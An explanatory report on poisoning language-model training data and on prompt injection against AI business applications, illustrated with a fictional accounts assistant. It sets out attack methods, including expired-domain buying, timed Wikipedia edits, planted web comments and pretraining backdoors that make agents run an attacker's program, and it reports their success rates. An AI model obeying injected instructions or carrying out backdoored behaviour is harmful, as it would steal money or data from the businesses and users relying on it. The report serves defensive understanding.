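# Poisoning of general-purpose language models and attacks on the business applications built on them

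## How a language model is trained, how a business application uses it, and where each can be attacked

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Few organisations train general-purpose models, but many more businesses rent or download one and build an application around it, such as a helpdesk chatbot or a program that sorts incoming post. An attacker can corrupt the model during training, usually by planting text that its developer will collect, or attack the application without changing the model.

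*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls. Training data control lets an attacker insert or alter some of the data from which a model learns. Model control lets an attacker change the model's parameters directly. Resource control lets an attacker edit documents or web pages that an application takes in while it runs, and query access lets an attacker send requests to the system.

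### Training and the people who supply the data

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights (written $\theta$), and at each position in a text it computes a probability for every possible next token. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the training program tries to make this sum small:

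$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The sum is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually followed. After each batch of text, the program calculates how the sum would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. In its simplest form, the step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the move. The finished model consists of these weights, with no record of which document moved which weight, so a developer who discovers a malicious page after training cannot remove its effect on the model by deleting the page.

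Commercial developers describe their training data only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI documents its Olmo models in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), academic PDFs, GitHub code, Wikipedia and other sources. A shorter phase called midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens of higher quality, and then another phase on long documents. The developers rated web pages by quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. Because such a filter favors useful, well-written pages, a fluent malicious page might pass it and even be repeated. Synthetic data, which is generated by another model, can also contain text that came from strangers. For example, 5.9 billion of the midtraining tokens are questions and answers derived from Reddit posts.

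A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer requests dependably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations with the same objective as in pretraining. Preference training adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

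Post-training takes much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused most of the Olmo 3 procedure, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining. One poisoned example therefore makes up a far larger share of the data at this stage, but its share may not determine whether an attack succeeds. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute corrupted models of several sizes with about 250 documents each time.

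People unknown to the developer write much of the pretraining text. Meta's training data includes publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts, and Google (2026) lists public web documents, code, images and audio for its Gemini models. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports more than a million hours of video, some of it as transcripts and captions. It gives a collection date as late as 6 August 2026 for some of the data, so recently posted material can enter a current model.

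It is less clear how much outsiders can influence post-training data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that this data is usually private and safe, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may gather instructions and preference ratings from large numbers of people. The Olmo 3 recipe suggests that outsiders can influence the data, since about 302,000 of its fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT. Attackers could also poison a model by writing to a business that fine-tunes it on customer correspondence.

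### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means planting or altering data so that a model trained on it, or an application that looks it up, behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues limit the term to the training stage and distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, for instance by offering a doctored one for others to build on. But they also list "knowledge base poisoning" among the techniques for attacking a running application, which fits the wider definition.

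Some poisoning degrades a model's answers for everyone, whereas a backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be a word, an odd sequence of characters or a circumstance such as a type of file. The payload is what the attacker wants the model to say or do once the attack takes effect.

Hu and colleagues built an example that shows all the parts. Their attacker doesn't know how the developer trains the model and can only add documents to the pretraining text, up to a thousandth of the total. The developer then post-trains the model on clean data to act as an agent that operates a computer's command line. The payload is a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that program at any time, so they don't have to decide what damage to do when they poison the data. The researchers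 tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary file paths containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own machine supplies. The backdoor survived the clean post-training. Standard tests did not reveal it, since the poisoned models' average benchmark scores after pretraining were within one point of an unpoisoned model's. However, the models were small, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights.

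### The parts of an application, and an example

A business that uses a trained model usually doesn't change its weights but adapts it through the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers. At a fictional pump manufacturer, for example, the accounts department runs an assistant that reads suppliers' emails, looks up contracts and prepares payments.

The company has written system instructions, which the application places at the start of the context every time. Under these instructions, the assistant may prepare a payment only against a signed contract, must never exceed the agreed price, and must leave the release of money to a clerk. When an invoice arrives, the application searches the contract store and copies the passages that best match the invoice into the context. This step, called retrieval, lets the assistant use documents that were not in the model's training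 data. Memory is a file of notes, such as a supplier's usual payment date, that the application saves during one task and supplies in later ones.

Tools let the assistant act. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model then produces the next step. An application that works in this loop is called an agent. Permissions determine which tools it has and what each can access. The pump maker's assistant can read one mailbox and the contract store, send email, and queue a payment.

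An outsider's text enters this arrangement at more points than the mailbox:

- Emails and their attachments. Anyone who knows the address can write to it, and an attached invoice can hold text that a clerk would never see, for example in white letters on a white page.
- The contract store. Suppliers drafted many of the contracts and nearly all of the annexes and price lists. Retrieval may bring up a passage months after someone filed it.
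- Memory. If the assistant notes from an email that a supplier has changed banks, the claim returns in later tasks without the email from which it came.
- Tool results. A check of a supplier's website returns whatever the supplier, or someone who has broken into the site, put there.
- Tool descriptions. The application tells the model in words what each tool does, and where the company has installed another firm's connector, that firm wrote the words.
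- The weights. The text of millions of strangers shaped them before the company bought access, and the company has no practical means of checking it.

Only the system instructions and the clerk's own requests originate inside the company.

What an attacker can gain depends on the assistant's permissions. Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' objectives under integrity, privacy, availability and misuse. A draft payment with a swapped account number would violate integrity, and an email that sends one supplier's prices to a competitor would violate privacy. An instruction that gives the assistant an endless task would make it unavailable to the clerks. Misuse means getting the system to produce output its owner has forbidden. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, proposes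 judging the risk by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. At the pump maker, that would include access to the payment queue, so it matters that a clerk still releases the money.

### Why prompt injection is possible

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats untrusted text in its context as an instruction. It resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which the attacker types a database command into a form field and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

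Language models have no such separation. The application joins the system instructions, the clerk's request, the email, the retrieved contract and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the probability of the next token from the whole sequence. Developers mark the parts with tags, special tokens that label a passage as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but a tag is only another token that shifts the prediction. Nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in an email from influencing the output just as a sentence from the clerk would.

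Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how little the tags can affect which role a model assigns to text. They placed identical web passages inside different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that style outweighed the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded in 2% of the cases where this measure showed the least confusion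 about roles and in 70% of those where it showed the most. For the pump maker, this suggests that the model may give an email worded like a clerk's request some of the authority it gives the clerk.

Whether better training can close the gap is disputed. Developers train models to rank system instructions above users' requests and to treat tool results only as information, which makes known attacks less successful. Ye and colleagues argue that much of this gain comes from recognising familiar attack wording, which fails against new wording. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that others can induce to misuse its privileges. This is a judgement based on how the models work, not a proof, but nobody has yet found a fix comparable to the one for SQL injection.

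In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the overriding instruction, as when a dishonest clerk tells the assistant to disregard the price limit. In indirect prompt injection, a third party who never touches the application hides instructions in something it will read, as when a supplier conceals a line in an invoice telling the assistant to use a different bank account. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the user is often the victim of indirect injection. They define a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to bypass restrictions on a model's output, for example a clerk getting the assistant to write malicious software. The terms overlap in practice, because an attacker can use the wording of a jailbreak inside an indirect injection. Indirect injection is usually the greater risk for a business whose assistant takes requests only from its own staff but reads mail from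 everyone.

### The two kinds of attack compared

| | Attack on the underlying model | Attack on the application |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control of some training data (web pages, fine-tuning examples, ratings) or of the model's weights | Ability to send requests, or to place text in an email, document, web page, memory or tool result that the application reads |
| When it takes place | Before release, or during later fine-tuning; a backdoor then waits for its trigger | While the application is running |
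| Who is affected | Potentially every application built on the model | Users of the application that takes in the text, and the business that runs it |
| How long it lasts | As long as the corrupted weights remain in use; further training may not remove it | One task for a single email; longer if the text stays in a document store or in memory |
| What repairs it | Retraining from clean data, or changing to another model | Removing the text, clearing memory, correcting the software and narrowing permissions; the model remains open to new injections |

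An attacker can also combine the two. The rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining does nothing until the agent reads the string, which could arrive in a supplier's email to the pump maker. A filter that looks for hidden instructions might let that email through, since it would contain a meaningless string but no instruction.

Several kinds of evidence exist on these attacks. Measurements of training data show how much text an outsider could place there, but not whether anyone has done so deliberately. Controlled experiments establish cause and effect, mostly in models much smaller than the commercial ones. Contests show what skilled people can achieve under favourable rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which contestants saw the agent's conversation before writing their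 attacks. It presents their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as real-world frequencies. When researchers demonstrate a flaw in a product, such as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, they prove that an attack was possible in software that companies were using. Reports of live attacks prove that someone tried, but they cover only the attempts that somebody noticed.

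## Measurements of how an outsider's text reaches training data

Until 2023, most poisoning researchers assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data, and measured the resulting damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get malicious content into a widely used dataset. Their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published in 2024, describes two cheap ways to do it. An outsider can buy web addresses that a dataset still points to, or edit Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it.

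### Buying expired domains

Some datasets are too large, or raise too many copyright and privacy problems, to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with short descriptions, and users download the content themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images with their captions. The list stays fixed after publication, but the content at each address can change. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can register it and serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The attacker cannot change the captions or add addresses to the list.

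Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets in 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They then ranked those domains by images per dollar. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But some of COYO-700M's domains had expired during the year it took to build the list, so on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

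To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also altered a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. Replacing 1,000 images per target made the model mislabel the chosen picture for 60% of the targets. They searched only two datasets for evidence that anyone had carried out the attack, and found none.

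Buying a lapsed domain is a less direct route into a language model trained on Common Crawl, because Common Crawl stores the page itself when its crawler visits. The buyer can still publish text there, but it has no effect unless the crawler returns and the developer's filters keep the page.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers download Wikipedia as a snapshot, a complete copy that the site produced on the 1st and 20th of each month at the time of the study. An edit that is in place when the copying program reaches the article stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it a minute later. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random moment has little chance of entering a training set.

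The copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, which made its timing predictable. If $t_0$ is the announced start of the current snapshot, and $t'_0$ and $t'_i$ are the times at which the previous snapshot started and reached article $i$, the program will reach that article again at about

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t'_i - t'_0)$$

Wikipedia does not publish $t'_i$, but it can be worked out from the edit history, because it falls between the last edit included in the old snapshot and the first edit left out. Most of the resulting predictions were right to within about half an hour.

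An attacker who edits too early risks a reversion, and one who edits too late misses the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of edits that would avoid both:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}(1 - r_i(a))(1 - m_i(a))$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, and $a$ is how far the attacker shifts each edit from its predicted copying time. $r_i(a)$ is the probability that editors revert the edit before the program copies the article, and $m_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. At the best value of $a$, the formula gives 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so their timing is easier to predict.

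The researchers calculated these shares from 18 months of edit records and made no edits themselves. They do not expect anyone to reach such shares in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast accounts can edit and blocks abusive ones. For an attacker targeting a single article, though, the estimate may be too low, because it assumes only one attempt and a persistent attacker could repeat the edit after each reversion.

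### What the keepers of datasets changed

The remedy for expired domains is for the dataset's maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The download program discards any file that does not match its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download program, an option to check them.

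Checking hashes discards a lot of harmless data, because the match also fails when a site merely resizes an image. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. LAION-400M's maintainers therefore made the check optional. Three large datasets that appeared after the researchers first released their findings had no hashes.

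The researchers proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

The US National Security Agency and partner agencies later issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025). According to the summary in CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the agencies warn of both attacks, repeat the $60 figure and recommend hashes.

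### Posting comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the Olmo 3 models, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who uses software to post comments across the web, without owning any of the pages or knowing which ones a developer will collect. It examines how often such a comment would remain after the developer has crawled the page, extracted its text and filtered the result.

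They estimated this as a product of three probabilities for a page taken at random from a crawl:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{has comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters})$$

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous step. To estimate the first, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

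For the second, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran Resiliparse, a program that removes menus and other clutter from a page. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

For the third, they applied filters that the Olmo 3 developers had published. The first filter uses fixed rules, such as a list of blocked addresses and limits on length, repetition and the proportion of symbols. It passed 28.8% of the pages. The second keeps a page if a classifier gives it more than a 65% probability of being English and it contains at least two common English function words, and 40.4% of the remaining pages passed. The third scores the quality of the writing against a threshold that depends on the topic, and it passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters passed $0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 0.055$,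 or 5.5%. The whole calculation is then

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of pages. For a million crawled pages, it works out as follows:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| Page passes the fixed rules | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
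| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but not because of the poison. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters judge a page as a whole, so a short comment on a well-written English article is usually kept or removed along with the article. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. An attacker therefore seems to gain more from choosing good pages than from polishing the comment.

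The researchers compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% to show that comments could reach more documents. The comparison is rough because it counts a page with one or two planted sentences the same as a whole encyclopedia article, and it assumes that the attacker has commented on every page that has a comment section.

The experiments mentioned earlier, by Anthropic and two British institutes, used about 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into training data at a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need about 190,000 pages picked at random. But an attacker would skip pages that have no comments, and the success rate on the rest is about 4%, so about 6,300 comments would be enough.

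Several obstacles would raise that number. In another sample from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment systems, but only 84,429 (23%) had a form that people could use without an account. Spam filters and moderators would delete some comments, and server-side protections don't show up in a saved page, so even the 3.4% may be too high. The crawler would also have to visit after the attacker posted. But spammers routinely use software that posts thousands of comments, so these obstacles do not make the attack impractical.

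The researchers simulated all the comments on real pages. They posted actual comments only to copies of WordPress, a common website program, on their own machines, and confirmed that automated posts appeared in the page and in the extracted text. They used Common Crawl as a stand-in for the crawlers of commercial developers and tested only the Olmo 3 filters. Closed laboratories may filter more or less strictly, so the 0.13% estimate does not apply to them. The estimate also covers only whether the text reaches the training data. The same team trained small models on such comments and found an effect, which belongs with the pretraining experiments.

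Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the page. Developers could also give less weight to pages on which anyone can post, or compare successive crawls and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. The drawback is that developers often want text from the public, like the Reddit material in Olmo 3.

### Why advertisements failed

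An attacker can also pay to put text on thousands of pages through advertising, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined on 330,567 pages from the same Common Crawl release. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that fetch advertisements in a visitor's browser.

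Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most ad slots then filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site, whose content the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it; it was topic links generated by Google and stray pieces of code. The study covered only ads that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page itself.

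### Rewriting pages with a model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

The random characters in gibberish poison survived in 1.2% of documents, and poison that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. False claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. The fourth kind of poison paired harmful answers with a trigger. The answers survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

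Rewriting may therefore protect well against a backdoor that depends on a rare string, because a paraphrase tends to drop the string and separate the trigger from the payload. It protects much less well against a fluent false statement, which a faithful paraphrase is supposed to preserve. The test did not cover the file-path triggers that Hu and colleagues used, which fall somewhere between the two because a paraphrase might well keep a company's name.

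### Deliberately wrong text in public archives

The comments were simulated, but some website owners who object to AI companies taking their content use programs that serve generated pages to real crawlers. Nepenthes traps a crawler in an endless series of linked nonsense pages to waste its time. Poison Fountain supplies technical text and code with deliberate errors, so that models trained on them will learn the errors.

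Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced these pages into Common Crawl. They checked eight sites that Reddit users had named as serving such material, and downloaded every stored page to confirm its contents. The crawls from January to June 2026 held 564 distinct documents from three of the sites: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a homemade trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. All three sites belonged to the tools' developers. The total is more than 250, but the documents behind that figure all taught a model the same response to the same trigger, whereas most of these pages are unrelated nonsense.

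Few such pages seem to get from Common Crawl into training datasets. FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl, includes earlier crawls that had captured some of the Nepenthes pages. Two of those crawls had stored 36 Nepenthes pages, and Zhang and colleagues found one when they searched the FineWeb documents from those two crawls. They expected about that many, because 3% of the archived Nepenthes pages had passed when they reproduced FineWeb's filters.

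For Poison Fountain's text, the outcome depended heavily on the filters. The researchers ran it through the published procedures behind three open datasets, along with an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl and genuine technical documentation:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl sample | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
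| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM-baseline removed nearly all the poison, along with nearly everything else. FineWeb's filters removed a larger share of the genuine documentation than of the poison. They caught most of the poison they removed with a rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical writing often breaks, and they removed none of it for being wrong. The researchers confirmed how much form matters by building a nonsense page, which passed FineWeb's filters 91.9% of the time. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, the rate fell to 16.4%.

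Poisoned code was even harder to filter. In a hand-checked sample, 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code documents contained an error such as faulty logic or misuse of a real programming interface. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open project for training models on code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned files. A program exists that does this automatically, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much poisoned code had reached repositories.

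The researchers trained no models on the material and tested no commercial developer's filters, so its effect on current products is unknown. They advise developers to check whether code works and whether factual claims are true, which takes far more work than checking punctuation. Blocking known sources is easier, since Reddit users had already publicly named all three sites whose pages reached Common Crawl.

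## Experiments that poison pretraining data

Poisoned text that passes a developer's filters does harm only if training on it changes the finished model. Because pretraining is so expensive, researchers before 2024 poisoned large language models only in the later stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison pretraining and check whether the effect survived post-training.

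### Four attacks with 0.1% of the training data

They used the original OLMo models' code to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the amount used for the original models. The attacker supplied one in every thousand tokens.

The poison consisted of invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Developers mark the turns of a conversation with a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers, and an outsider cannot know which template a developer will use. The researchers therefore wrote the poison in the templates of five other models. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on clean conversations and then gave it clean preference training, both of which included safety examples. They tried four attacks:

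- In the gibberish attack, the model answers with random characters when the trigger appears. A publisher could put such a trigger on its own pages to stop AI products from using them.
- In the prompt-theft attack, the model repeats the text that came before the trigger, which could expose a company's system instructions.
- In the jailbreak attack, the model complies with a harmful request if the trigger follows it.
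- The belief attack has no trigger. The model learns to prefer one product to a rival, or to get a fact wrong, such as which of two US states is larger.

To recognise gibberish automatically, the researchers had a second, ordinary model compute the perplexity of each answer:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is low when the second model assigns each token a high probability given the tokens before it. The researchers counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means the geometric mean of its token probabilities was below 1%.

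Three of the four attacks survived post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and the poisoned models wrote as normally as clean ones without it. In all but the smallest model, the prompt-theft trigger extracted more text than a handwritten request for the prompt did from a clean model. The belief attack moved models towards the attacker's choice on questions that were not in the poisoned data.

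The jailbreak did not survive post-training. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, although their answers often became incoherent. The jailbreak may have failed because the safety examples trained the models to refuse harmful requests, while nothing in post-training dealt with random characters. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models with so little pretraining may have been unable to write coherent harmful answers.

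The researchers then repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. At 0.001%, or a million tokens, it still clearly survived post-training. They found no clear effect at 0.0001%.

"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" argues that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the original OLMo data, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of that data. The argument is weaker now because Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later OLMo dataset. Even Carlini and colleagues also thought the 6.5% figure unrealistic.

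### Whether the share or the number of documents matters

Poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data becomes harder as datasets grow. For the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the study by Anthropic and two British institutes, tested whether the amount of poison has to grow with the dataset and found that 250 documents were enough.

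The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each setup, for a total of $8 \times 3 \times 3 = 72$ models.

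Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker's share of the largest model's training data was

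$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same 420,000 tokens were a much larger share of the smaller datasets, but this made little difference to the result:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
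| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training. After training on the same number of poisoned documents, a large model and a small one showed about the same effect, although the large one had processed far more clean text by then.

The reason clean text dilutes the poison so little is not obvious. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that a rare trigger almost never appears in clean text, so clean documents give the model few chances to learn a different response to it.

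Zhang and colleagues' earlier results fit this account when converted into tokens. In their experiments, gibberish poison had a clear effect at a million tokens but not at 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack failed with 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and succeeded with 420,000. The two teams used different poison and different tests, so the agreement is only rough.

Gibberish is easy to teach, so the researchers also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, instead of training from scratch. They varied how often a poisoned batch occurred and how much of each batch was poison. The success rate (the share of triggered texts in which the model changed language) again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model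 had seen.

The one exception was that the model needed more poison when it was concentrated in a few batches. Training adjusts the weights once per batch, and the researchers suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate adjustments. Poison scattered across the web would normally be spread over many batches, which helps the attacker.

In another test, they gave the model entirely poisoned batches, starting from three points in its training. Each time, it learned the backdoor after about four batches of 1,024 samples, or about 4,000 samples in total, regardless of how much clean text it had already read. Concentrating the poison probably increased the number of samples needed, but the test shows that 250 is a result for one attack and not a general threshold.

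### What further clean training does

Developers normally keep training a model after it has seen any particular poisoned document. To test the effect of this further training, Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed the poison into the data. They had too few cases to explain the difference.

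In one run, five poisoned batches came shortly before the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch schedule. The backdoor's success rate then declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further reduction took much more training than the one before. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes also reacted to strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon made these false alarms rare, which would give a developer fewer chances to notice the backdoor by accident.

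Ordinary pretraining on clean text is a weaker test of whether an attack survives than post-training, which deliberately changes the model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training, and they don't claim to have demonstrated a complete attack on a finished assistant. Their experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data test a different kind of attack, in which the attacker has access to a later stage of training.

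This seems to conflict with the gibberish attack of 2024, which survived. The form of the poison may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as conversations so that it would carry over to a chatbot, while Souly and colleagues put the trigger in the middle of ordinary documents. But the two teams also used different models and post-training, and neither compared the two forms directly.

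### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Hu and colleagues planted the most serious payload so far, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They pretrained each of their three models on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration is an ordinary-looking document, such as a manual page, forum answer or programmer's note about a fix, which states that the command belongs with the trigger but contains no conversation for the model to imitate.

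The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents. To keep them varied, it listed 20 technical fields and 500 topics in each, then wrote about each topic in up to 50 styles. For the declarations, this gives $20 \times 500 \times 50 = 500{,}000$ documents, or about 200 tokens each at the main poisoning rate of 0.1%.

As triggers, the researchers used a rare string and ordinary file paths with a company's name in them. They tested each model on about 1,000 requests and drew 32 answers to every request. These were the averages over three training runs for the largest model, with 4 billion weights, after all post-training:

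| Trigger | Form of the poison | Requests with at least one success in 32 answers | Success per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | Declarations | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary file path | Demonstrations | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | Declarations | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agent had a 50.9% chance of issuing the command when it met the trigger once. The headline figure of 92.7% is the chance of at least one success over repeated encounters. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. This is reasonable for an agent with thousands of users, but it overstates the risk in a single task.

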